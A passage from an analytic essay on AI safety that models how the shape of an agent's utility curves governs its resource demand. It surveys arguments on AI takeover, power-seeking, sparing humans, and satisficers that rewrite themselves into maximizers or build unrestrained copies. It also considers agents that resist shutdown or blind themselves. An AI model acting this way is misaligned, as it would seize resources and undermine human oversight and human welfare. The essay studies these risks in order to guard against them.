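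Some moral views contain a linear objective of this kind. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, distinguishes values that are *resource-satiable* from those that aren't. His example of an insatiable view is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten others exist or ten billion. He also gives a formula for combining an open-ended value, U₁, with a bounded one, U₂, which runs from 0 to 1. When U₁ is positive, the formula is U₁(1 + γU₂), leaving out a tiny extra term. With γ = 0.1, the agent would give up as much as 9 percent of U₁ to satisfy U₂ completely, however large U₁ became. This protects the bounded value, but the agent still wants as much of U₁ as it can get.

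### Whether one open-ended preference is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares build a prediction about AI on this kind of sum. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, also from the book's supplement, they compare our wish for oxygen with our wish to make the world better. A diver with broken equipment will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile it. Improving the world has no such stopping point. A person with both wishes is insatiable overall, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI with many complicated preferences. It needs only one that never satiates to prefer that all the remaining resources go to that one. (They also argue that a satiable agent might gather resources to make sure of a goal or to defend it, which is a separate problem.)

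When resources are free, the conclusion about sums is right even for a saturating preference, because another unit always adds a little value. When the agent counts a cost, the result depends on the shape of the preference. At a cost of 0.001 per unit, a saturating preference of the form 1 − e^(−x) would add about 6.9 units to the agent's demand, while a linear one with a weight above 0.001 would make demand unlimited. The argument therefore holds only if the preference is close to linear or the cost is close to zero.

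The other step is that an AI with many preferences probably has at least one of the open-ended kind. If each preference independently had a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, an agent with 20 preferences would have a 64 percent chance of having at least one open-ended preference, and an agent with 50 would have a 92 percent chance. Nobody knows the real chance, and independence is doubtful because one training process produces all the preferences. A designer who writes down each curve can check that none is linear, but this is little help with a language model because nobody writes down its preferences.

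The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the prediction in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he published when he was about to join the AI company Anthropic. He doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that AIs will have many diverse drives, since an AI might instead care about a single thing, such as some strange version of reward. His more important objection is that an AI can have an ambition that doesn't determine what it does. It might want the resources that a takeover would bring and still reject takeover because it is averse to the methods or to the consequences of failing. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover has effectively no downside for an AI, and he thinks this is a bad assumption for AIs of intermediate ability.

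Concave curves make the risk of failure a much stronger deterrent. Suppose an agent has 100 units and can stake them all on an attempt that yields a million units if it succeeds and leaves nothing if it fails. A linear agent accepts if the chance of success is above 0.01 percent. An agent with the single objective ln(1+x) needs a chance of at least 33 percent, and one with 1 − e^(−x) needs near certainty. But an agent with the score ln(1+x) + 0.1z accepts at about 0.011 percent, almost the same as the linear agent, because the open-ended linear term removes the caution as well as the restraint on demand.

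Carlsmith relies more on motives that apply directly to actions, such as refusing to break the law whatever the gain. He concedes that an AI with ambitious goals may look for a harmful route that its rules don't cover. He also expects people to want some AIs to pursue long-range goals when instructed, though he sees less commercial reason to build AIs that care about the indefinite future. His case is therefore strongest for an agent with few dangerous options, and it weakens as the agent's growing capability gives it more of them and makes them easier to carry out.

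Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason for their view, which can't be settled with a formula. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they call the reasoning about satisfied and unsatisfied preferences a simplification. Underlying it is their claim that a mind which just pushes towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than one which pushes a little, stops, and avoids building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of past research, but they don't report an experiment that tests it.

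An agent that can be fully satisfied may still demand a lot of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be satisfied only with a whole solar system or a galaxy. The squared penalty in the table stops at 10 only because someone chose that number. An unmet need can also drive an agent to extremes, however small the need is. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such preferences to hunger, which is cheap to satisfy today and compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone would lie or steal to eat. A low setpoint is therefore safest when the agent can reach it by acceptable means.

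### Counting resource use as an objective

A designer can also include resource use directly in the score. *Laziness in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an agent could minimize the energy it uses or the computation it needs for planning, which it could also measure in joules. The proposal includes a warning that this wouldn't offer guarantees.

Penalizing resource use has an advantage over penalizing effort, because the penalty per unit doesn't fall as the agent gets better at gathering. If the agent with the score ln x + ln y + 0.1z loses 0.2 for every unit it takes, it takes 5 units each for x and y and ignores z, even if it could collect a billion units in a second. But the agent might learn to produce more from each unit. If one unit yields 3 of z, it adds 0.3 to the score, which exceeds the penalty, so demand is again unlimited.

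If an agent faces a fixed charge per unit of resources, a curvature of 1 or more keeps its resource use from rising as technology improves. For example, if the charge is 0.1 per unit and an objective's yield rises from 1 to 10, the agent's resource use for that objective rises from 100 to 1,000 units when the curve is 2√x, stays at 10 when it is ln x, and falls from 3.2 to 1 when it is −1/x.

If the designer can't rule out a linear objective, the penalty per unit should grow with total resource use. With a total penalty of 0.001R², where R is the agent's total resource use, the agent with x, y and z stops at 50 units, because the penalty for the next unit would exceed the 0.1 that z would add. If the yield of z rises thirtyfold, the agent stops at 1,500. Its demand is finite but still depends on what it can do with each unit, which only an absolute cap would avoid.

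In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one and leave the job to it, or alter itself to remove its laziness. This is a serious problem if the agent counts only its own effort. A designer could respond by counting all the resources used as a result of the agent's actions, including by other machines it sets to work. But somebody would have to decide which consumption the agent caused, and the agent would score better if the measurement missed some of it. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that current training methods could instil lasting laziness, and they expect AI companies to have little interest in trying, because users pay for agents that work hard.

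### What people do as they get richer

Human spending offers a rough test of how objectives with diminishing returns combine. An *Engel curve* shows how a household's spending on one good changes with its income. The statistician Ernst Engel found in 1857 that poorer families spent a larger share of their income on food, and the pattern has largely held since. Americans spent about 17 percent of their disposable income on food in 1960 and about 10 percent in 2000.

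Total consumption kept growing even as food consumption leveled off. Adjusted for inflation, the average American consumed more than twice as much in 2000 as in 1960. Some of the money went to larger amounts of familiar things, such as housing and travel, and some went to goods that hardly anyone could buy in 1960, such as home computers. A new good acts like a new objective, whose first units have high marginal utility. So even if each want were satiable, total demand could keep growing as long as new wants appeared.

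Lighting shows how much demand can grow when a good becomes very cheap. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, who study the history of energy, estimated that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while income per person had grown fifteenfold. Each person used about 6,500 times as much light. If people had kept spending the same share of their income on light, as maximizing a sum of logarithms implies, they would have used about 45,000 times as much. Demand therefore grew less than logarithmic returns imply, but it still grew by a factor of thousands.

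John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people might need to work only fifteen hours a week. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and needs for superiority over others, which he thought might be insatiable. Working hours have fallen substantially since then, so people have taken some of their gains as leisure, but a full-time job in rich countries still takes far more than fifteen hours a week. Part of the reason may be the desire for status, which could remain open-ended even when people can satisfy many of their other objectives.

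Spending is an imperfect measure of resource demand. Energy use per person in the United States has declined since its peak in the 1970s even though consumption has kept growing, but some of the energy is now used abroad to make imported goods. People also need time to enjoy what they buy and can't copy themselves, limits that an AI might not share. The evidence from economies counts against the idea that diminishing returns on each good will make total demand level off, but it doesn't show how steeply an artificial agent's demand would grow.

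### Limits on repeated behaviours

In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) propose *hormetic alignment*, which is meant to give every repeated behaviour its own stopping point. They take the idea from hormesis, the pattern in which a small dose of something helps and a large dose harms. They claim to solve the "paperclip maximizer" scenario, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all available matter into them.

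Their method treats each repetition of a behaviour as a dose of a drug. A dose triggers a short pleasant response in the people affected, followed by a weaker but longer unpleasant one. If the doses come too close together, the unpleasant responses add up until they outweigh the pleasant ones. The simulation finds the best number or rate of repetitions, and also the *hormetic limit*, beyond which the overall effect is harmful.

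Henry and colleagues apply this to an imaginary office of ten people. For a steady supply, the best rate is 0.015 paperclips a minute, about one an hour, and the limit is 0.025. For a single batch, the best number is 5 and the limit is 12. They got these results by adjusting one parameter of the unpleasant response until the best values matched what they had decided the office needed. The simulation therefore shows that the model can represent a known limit, but not what the limit should be.

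Changing paperclips from a linear objective to a satiable one stops an agent from making endless paperclips in one batch, provided the curve is right. A limit on the production rate is weaker because the total can keep growing. At 0.025 paperclips a minute, an agent could make about 13,000 a year for as long as it ran.

A larger gap is that each of the agent's other behaviours has a separate limit, and these limits add up, as setpoints do. While the agent is on, the published procedure repeatedly lists possible actions and carries out the best one. Once paperclips reach their limit, the agent moves on to something else, unless doing nothing is an option and ranks best. A single action can also use a lot of resources. Building a factory counts as one repetition, so the agent could stay within its limit for factories while using far more resources than making paperclips by hand would.

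The agent estimates limits for new behaviours from similar behaviours in a database, and asks a person if it finds none. Henry and colleagues warn that some settings of the model produce curves that stay positive at every dose, and that designers would have to exclude these. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions about human emotions have not been fully validated. They suggest trying the method on Voyager, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Elsewhere they say the method complements other techniques and doesn't fully guarantee safety, which is easier to defend than the claim to have solved the paperclip case. To limit an agent's total consumption, a designer would still have to add an objective that counts resource use across all its behaviours.

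## Why uncertainty can make a satisfied agent gather more

An agent with setpoints of 20 for A, B and C stops at 60 units only if it knows what each unit of effort will produce. Suppose each unit has a one in ten chance of producing nothing, and the agent has to commit its effort before it sees the results. If it's penalized for the square of any deviation, in either direction, it does best to spend 22 units on each objective, or 66 in all. If only shortfalls are penalized, every further unit makes a shortfall slightly less likely without adding any penalty, so the agent uses all the units it has, whether that's 100 or 100 million.

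The two-sided penalty limits how much the agent gathers because spare output pushes the measured quantity past its setpoint. But the agent might protect itself in ways that don't add to that quantity, such as building sensors to check the count or walls to guard the stock.

### Always a little short of certain

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known argument that a finite goal can still reward unlimited effort. Bostrom argues that an AI asked to make a million paperclips and no more might still keep building equipment to check its work. His reason is that a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it expects more utility from counting the paperclips again than from halting. He makes an exception for AIs with a special kind of motivation, and for goals that penalize very wide-ranging effects on the world.

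The argument has four premises:

- The agent's score keeps rising with the probability that it has met the target, right up to certainty.
- That probability never reaches 1.
- Some further action can always raise it.
- The action costs less, by the agent's own score, than the extra probability is worth.

It's reasonable to think that the probability never reaches 1, since any camera or memory might be faulty. (A program that stores probabilities to sixteen digits would eventually round it to 1, however.)

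It's less clear that the agent can always raise the probability. A recount helps only if the agent can replace any paperclips that turn out to be missing. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at noon today, checking after noon is worthless because nothing the agent does then can affect the result, but a goal with no deadline has no such cutoff.

The premise about how much value the agent loses by recounting matters most. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent is 99.9 percent sure after its first count, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The recounts add 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and so on to the expected value. If each one also subtracts 0.000001, the agent stops after three recounts. If each subtracts a million times less, it stops after nine.

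But recounts with the same camera may repeat the same mistake, so the agent might keep needing new equipment. If its doubt is 0.001 divided by the number of units of equipment, it wants about 32 units at the higher cost and 32,000 at the lower one. It wants an unlimited amount only when checking has no cost.

Side effects can also deter the AI from gathering more. If it seized a power station to run its checks, people might shut it down and recycle its paperclips. Once its doubt is down to one in a trillion, even a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome outweighs the benefit of more checking. But this deterrent weakens as the AI gets better at resisting people, and it doesn't apply to harm that doesn't affect the paperclips.

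In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas similarly warns that an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might devote the entire universe's resources to verifying that it is safe. He proposes giving safety measures diminishing returns. But extra certainty already has diminishing returns, as the recounts show, and an agent that ignores the resources it uses will still keep checking. A designer could end the checking altogether by setting a level of certainty that counts as enough.

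### Satisficers and maximizers

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option above some level. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes one that is satisfied when its expected utility reaches a target. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, the agent has no reason to make more or to keep counting once it is 90 percent sure that it has made 10.

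Armstrong argues that this agent may not stay a satisficer if it can modify itself. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so putting one in charge gives at least as much expected utility as leaving the satisficer in charge. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximizer is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find an exceptionally good way to rule this out.

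This shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer would choose it. If the satisficer already has an adequate plan, rewriting itself as a maximizer is no better by its own standard. Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer's only good option is to rewrite herself as a maximizer. She has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect an average of 9, so she can meet her target by becoming one before the toss.

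Another commenter pointed out that she could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including the decision to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. But it would do so only where nothing less reaches the target, and could still pick a modest strategy where several would reach it.

Armstrong's target applies to the average, so a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would satisfy it. A designer could instead cap the utility of each outcome at 9 before averaging. The gamble is then almost worthless, and the game show gives the agent no reason to become a maximizer because a tenth paperclip adds no utility. But the agent now scores highest when it is certain of having 9 paperclips, so it has a reason to keep checking that it has them.

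A designer could both cap each outcome at 9 and accept any plan that averages at least 8.9. This rules out the gamble and lets the agent stop checking. But a drastic plan, such as taking over a steelworks to make 9 paperclips, would still pass.

Requiring the agent to stay satisfied creates a different problem. Armstrong notes that an AI that must never let its expected utility fall below the target could blind itself or switch itself off to avoid learning anything that would lower that expectation.

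### Agents that build other agents

Even a satisficer that leaves its own code alone might build a maximizer. A commenter on Pihlakas's post imagines a lazy AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin. But it could rent server time and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability that the bin holds 100 paperclips from 99.99 to 99.9999 percent. The commenter describes this as a small benefit for no effort. Having other objectives wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI could pursue them while its copy built the fortress.

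Pihlakas agrees that this could happen and says that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. He rejects the zero-cost assumption because the main agent would be liable for whatever its sub-agent did. He also objects to giving any powerful agent a single objective. A properly built sub-agent would treat the wall as one instrumental objective among several, stop building when extending the wall was worth less than other work, and avoid disturbing the main agent's homeostatic variables.

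The reply about liability works only if the main agent's score includes that liability and the agent expects to be caught. The reply about proper construction describes the sub-agent a careful designer would want, but in the example the lazy AI designs the sub-agent and benefits from leaving those restraints out. If the main agent has other objectives that the fortress would harm, however, it has a reason to keep those objectives in its copy.

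Pihlakas's most persuasive reply is that somebody who orders 100 paperclips probably expects to take them away, so the agent doesn't need to keep 100 in the bin after it has delivered them. This reply works for tasks that end, but not for setpoints that an agent has to maintain, such as a patient's blood sugar.

### Saving for a bad year

Economists have studied a related motive in people called *precautionary saving*, the extra saving people do because their future income is uncertain. Suppose an agent has 100 units now and will receive either 50 or 150 later, with equal chance. It can save some units for later, and its score is the utility of what it uses now plus the average utility of what it uses later. With logarithmic utility, it gets the highest score by saving about 11.2 units. If it were certain to receive 100 later, it would save nothing.

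Suppose an agent has 100 units now and is equally likely to have 50 or 150 later. With logarithmic utility, its marginal utility is 0.01 at 100 units, 0.02 at 50 and about 0.0067 at 150. The average of the last two is 0.0133, so a unit is worth more later, on average, than now, and the agent saves. With a squared penalty for falling short of a setpoint of 200, marginal utility is 200 at 100 units, 300 at 50 and 100 at 150. The average of the last two is also 200, so the agent saves nothing.

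Hayne Leland made the general point in *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) that disliking risk isn't enough to produce precautionary saving. Marginal utility also has to be convex, which means that it falls more and more slowly. The table shows how much several agents save in the example. None of them has a reason to save if the later income is certain to be 100.

| Utility in each period | Units saved |
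|---|---|
| 2√x (ρ = 0.5) | 8.9 |
| ln x (ρ = 1) | 11.2 |
| −1/x (ρ = 2) | 14.8 |
| −e^(−x), as in MORE | 24.7 |
| squared shortfall from a setpoint of 200 | 0 |
| squared shortfall from a setpoint of 100 | 16.7 |
| squared shortfall from a setpoint of 75 | 25 |

Within the constant-curvature family, curves that balance objectives more strongly lead to more saving, up to a limit of 25 units, where the agent has as much now as it will have in the worst case later. For MORE, the amount saved depends on the units used to measure resources. If the agent measures them in hundreds, it saves only 6 of the original units.

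The squared penalty removes the precautionary motive only if the setpoint is at least as high as the most the agent might receive, which is 150 here. With a lower setpoint, a good year can bring more than the agent needs, but a bad year can still leave it short. The agent with a setpoint of 75 already has more than enough today, but it keeps 25 units in reserve. It has no reason to keep more, because 25 units cover the worst case. A two-sided penalty leads to the same choice if the agent can leave surplus resources unused.

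Miles Kimball's *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990) introduced a measure of the strength of this motive, called *prudence*. For a constant-curvature utility, prudence is (ρ + 1) divided by the amount the agent has. A small risk affects saving about as much as a certain future loss equal to half the risk's variance times prudence. In the logarithmic example, that loss is 25 units. The agent would spread it over both periods by saving 12.5 units, which is close to the exact amount of 11.2.

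*The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) separates uncertainty about income from uncertainty about the return on savings. Suppose an agent has 100 units and no later income, and whatever it saves will either shrink or grow by half, with equal chance. It saves 48.3 units if ρ is 0.5, 50 if its utility is logarithmic and 53.6 if ρ is 2. If its savings were safe, it would save 50 in every case. The risk of theft or decay can make an agent save either more or less, depending on the curvature of its utility function.

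The same reasoning applies to an agent that can gather more. If each unit carries a penalty of 0.01 to its score, an agent with utility ln x wants 100 units. If it also faces an even chance of gaining or losing 50 units, it wants about 121. When the penalty falls to 0.001 per unit, the same risk raises its demand only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. A risk of fixed size therefore matters most to an agent with few resources, and a lower penalty increases demand much more than caution does.

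### Rare disasters and endless upkeep

This reassuring result holds only if the penalty for losses isn't too steep. Under ELA, and under SFELLA, which treats losses the same way, a loss of 10 scores about −22,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss lowers the average score by 22, while a certain loss of 3 lowers it by 19. The agent would therefore accept a certain loss of 3 to remove a risk with an average loss of 0.01 units. Under a squared penalty, it would accept a certain loss of only about 0.32.

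Steep penalties can also remove any limit on the size of a reserve. Suppose an agent can build a reserve against a shortage of unpredictable size, where large shortages are exponentially less likely than small ones. Each unit stored lowers its score by 0.001. If the average shortage is half a unit, an agent using ELA stores 3.8 units. If the average is one unit or more, the penalty grows with the size of the shortage at least as fast as the probability falls. The expected penalty is then infinite however much the agent has stored, so it never has a reason to stop adding to the reserve. With a squared penalty and an average shortage of two units, the agent stops at 16.6 units.

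Loss-averse curves were designed to make agents cautious, and they may do so in a small test world with a few possible losses. In an open world, the same curves can lead an agent to prepare for less and less likely disasters. Making the penalty level off would limit this preparation, but the agent would then have little reason to improve an objective already far below its target.

Holding a setpoint indefinitely can also require an ever-larger reserve. Suppose an agent uses stored fuel to keep a hospital's lights on during power outages, and each outage has an even chance of continuing for another day. To keep the chance of running out during any of the next 1,000 outages below 1 percent, the agent needs 17 days of fuel. For a million outages, it needs 27 days. If long outages are more common, so that the chance of one lasting more than k days is 1/k, it needs 100,000 days of fuel for 1,000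 outages. If outages keep recurring forever, no fixed reserve is enough in either case.

A designer can avoid this by accepting some rate of failure. Under the first pattern, ten days of fuel are enough for all but about one outage in a thousand, however long the agent runs. The agent still burns fuel in every outage, so its total use grows with time. Pihlakas makes a similar point about needs that return a day after being satisfied, such as the human need for novelty, and suggests limiting the rate at which an agent pursues them.

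He also expects homeostatic agents to plan less far ahead, because people may change their setpoints. A shorter horizon reduces the reserve an agent needs, but uncertainty about future targets can also increase it. An agent that will have to meet whatever target it gets next has a reason to collect money, energy and other resources useful for many targets, unless its designer makes it indifferent to targets it doesn't yet have.

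### Power-seeking without maximizing

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximizing. In their main example, a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent can die immediately, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer survives in four of the six possible orders, because in those four a fruit has the highest utility.

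A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is never more likely to die than to survive. In two of the six orders, both acceptable outcomes are fruit, so it always survives. In the other four, one is a fruit and the other is death, so it has an even chance of surviving.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that a similar tendency holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The result covers agents that minimize utility and *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller set, at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it in this way. A program that always makes the same move isn't retargetable, so the result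 doesn't apply to it.

The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on satisficing alone. The satisficer from earlier, which accepts any plan averaging at least 8.9, may choose a plan that requires a lot of power simply because many acceptable plans do. But the theorem is based on a count of possible utility functions, and it doesn't show how likely any of them is. A homeostatic utility function gives its best scores to states near the setpoints. Rearranging the utilities at random could give the highest score to a warehouse of a billion paperclips, which the designer tried to exclude. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI, and that the results are not a concern if the AI is aligned with human interests.

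Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues on similar grounds. An agent acts on the values it has, so rearranging those values is little help in predicting what it will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those values swapped. Adding more crimes to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one.

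He also shows that the count depends on how the designer describes the options. If shutdown is a single state, most rearrangements favour avoiding it. If shutdown is instead a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, most rearrangements favour going there and never leaving. Similarly, dividing death into five separate outcomes in the Pac-Man example would make most rearrangements favour dying.

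Thorstad's reply is weaker if training can produce badly wrong values. He argues that language models understand human values too well for that, and his evidence is that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how a model would pursue a goal over a long task.

His other objection is close to Carlsmith's point that an agent can want power and still reject the methods of getting it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with many objectives would need to value the people it would harm in order to hold back, and adding concave curves or setpoints for paperclips, fuel and money doesn't make it value them.

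## What balancing leaves for interests with little or no weight

Diminishing returns might help an interest that an agent barely cares about, even if they change only how the agent divides its resources and not how many it takes. An agent that gathers everything it can reach and spends a thousandth of it on that interest does more for it than an agent that spends nothing on it. The share depends on the interest's weight and on how quickly returns diminish.

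### How a weight becomes a share

Suppose an agent has two objectives with equal yields and scores both with the constant-curvature formula. One has a weight of 1 and the other a much smaller weight, w. If the agent spends x₁ units on the first and x₂ on the second, the equal-marginal rule requires x₁^(−ρ) = w × x₂^(−ρ), so

x₂ / x₁ = w^(1/ρ)

The same is true of any pair of objectives, so with equal yields, each objective's share of the resources is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/ρ. The table shows what an interest gets if it has a millionth of its rival's weight, and what weight it would need to get a billionth of the resources.

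| Curvature ρ | Share at a millionth of the rival's weight | Weight needed for a billionth of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | nothing | at least as much as the rival |
| 0.5 | about a trillionth | about 1/32,000 |
| 1 (logarithm) | about a millionth | about a billionth |
| 2 | about a thousandth | about a billionth of a billionth |
| very large | about half | almost any |

Under ln(1+x), the best allocation gives the interest nothing until the budget reaches about a million units. The interest gets one unit from a budget of two million and about 1,000 from a budget of a billion, which is close to what it would get under ln(x).

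How much a low-weight interest receives can depend more on the competing objective's curve than on the weight. If the competing objective is linear and the low-weight interest is logarithmic, the score is x₁ + w ln x₂, and the agent spends w units on the interest however many it has. At a weight of one millionth, the interest gets a millionth of a unit whether the budget is a hundred units or a trillion. If both objectives follow the saturating curve 1 − e^(−x) and the weight is the same, the competing objective gets the first 13.8 units and the agent splits the rest equally, so a budget of 100 divides into about 57 and 43. If the competing objective has a setpoint, all resources beyond those needed to reach it are available for the low-weight interest.

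### Would a powerful AI spare humans a small share?

People who worry about AI have argued over whether an AI that was far more capable than humans and cared about them only slightly would leave them enough to live on if it took control of the world's resources.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI that gives humans no weight would kill them. Earth would freeze if the AI captured the Sun's output, the AI could also use the energy stored in living things, and people might build another powerful AI to compete with it. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and which remain because some people enjoy having them. Curvature doesn't protect an interest with zero weight, since zero to any positive power is still zero.

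Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. With so little at stake, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would spend more than that on all sorts of goals, such as treating fictional characters well. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. It adds that the main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive would be a delay in its industrial expansion, probably of less than a month.

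These estimates measure what an AI would give up by sparing humans, but whether it would do so depends on the shape of its preferences. In another exchange with Soares, Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He put humanity's kindness at more than a millionth. By this definition, an AI with a kindness of one billionth would spend a billionth of its resources on helping weaker agents. But if an AI gives human survival a billionth of the weight it gives everything else, humans get a billionth of the resources only if its utility curves are close to logarithmic.

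Christiano also suggested thinking of a mind as an economy of many smaller agents, some of them kind. If each agent controls a fixed fraction of the resources and uses it as it likes, the result is the same as under the logarithm. A mind that always acts on its strongest preference would behave more like one that maximizes a weighted sum.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the size of the Solar System doesn't make Earth safe. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to give you $77, because he would also have to want to. Yudkowsky adds that humans couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, because the AI could probably use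 it to produce more of what it values than they could.

A commenter objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't affect the argument about an AI that gives humans no weight. Another commenter imagined an AI asking why it should save an Earth for humans and not for each of the many earlier AI generations. With logarithmic returns, a total kindness of one millionth, split evenly among a thousand such claimants, leaves a billionth for each.

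The size of the Solar System matters if the AI gives human interests some weight and has diminishing returns on everything else. Suppose sparing Earth takes one unit of resources and adds v to the AI's score. If each unit used elsewhere adds 1 to the score, the AI spares Earth only if v is above 1, whether it has a hundred units or a trillion. Suppose instead that its score for everything else is ln x, where x is the number of units it uses there. If it has a million units, giving up one lowers that score by about a millionth, so any v above that is enough. With a trillion units, the threshold falls to about a trillionth.

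A delay to the AI's expansion is different because it reduces everything the AI would eventually have by some fraction. If that fraction is a billionth, the logarithmic AI loses a billionth of a point however large its resources become, while the linear AI's loss grows with its resources and eventually exceeds any fixed v.

Yudkowsky expects such an AI to have an open-ended preference. If that preference were linear, it would leave humans nothing, but a logarithmic preference is also open-ended and leaves them a share. Nobody has measured the curvature of a trained AI's preferences on this scale, so we can't tell from the table which side is right.

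High curvature would also magnify the effect of small harmful preferences. Christiano mentions that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. At ρ = 2, such a preference with a millionth of the total weight would get about a thousandth of the AI's resources, far more than converting Earth would require.

Despite his argument that sparing humans would take few resources, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. He thought humanity would most likely die because of conflict between powerful AIs, where a few days' head start could decide which AI gets most of the resources. An AI in that position might have to give up much more than a billionth of its resources to spare humans.

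### What the AI would care about

Even a generous share of resources helps people only if the AI uses it for something they want. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two kinds of slight concern. An AI might have the full set of human values at a low weight and act on them once its other values were saturated. Or it might have only some of those values, or distorted versions of them, which they think is much more likely. Their illustrations, which they don't offer as predictions, include an AI that grants every human wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, and one that counts nearly all animals equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous.

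Another of their examples is an AI that preserves humans but edits them to suit its other preferences. Concave curves give little protection here, because the AI may treat existing people and edited ones as substitutes. Suppose it has a single term for "humans", with a concave curve applied to their total value, and it values an edited person at 1.1 and an existing person at 1. If both require the same resources, the AI uses the term's whole share of resources for edited people, which is a corner solution within that share. More curvature would only make the share larger.

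In his replies under the 2023 post, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he didn't count an optimized copy of humanity as survival. Redwood Research describes a less drastic possibility, in which the AI destroys the biosphere but, because of a very small motivation, keeps people alive in shelters or as computer copies of their brains.

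Christiano replied that the target was wider than Soares suggested. People who try to help other creatures usually try something else if the creatures hate the help. An AI with the same habit could avoid doing anything as bad as killing everyone, without first working out what humans would want after long reflection. Soares conceded at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an uncontrolled AI would alter existing humans instead of killing them.

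Christiano's reply answers the worst examples, since people would object to most of them. But it assumes that the AI's concern includes listening to objections. A small weight on the number of living humans, or on how happy they look, would not include listening to them.

### Interests that the score leaves out

A designer may leave something out of the score altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's score, called a *proxy*, depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Reducing an omitted attribute frees resources without lowering the proxy, so an agent that keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can eventually pushes every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level.

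Suppose a person's utility is ln A + ln B + ln C + ln D, but the designer forgets D. There are 100 units of resources. At the start, A, B, C and D have 10 units each, and the other 60 are idle.

| A, B and C | D | Agent's score | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 10 | 6.91 | 9.21 |
| 30 each | 10 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 33 each | 1 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| 33.3 each | 0.1 | 10.52 | 8.21 |

The agent balances A, B and C perfectly throughout. At first it uses the idle resources, and the person benefits. Then it starts taking resources from D. In the last step, its score rises by 0.03 while the person's utility falls by about 2.3, to below its starting level.

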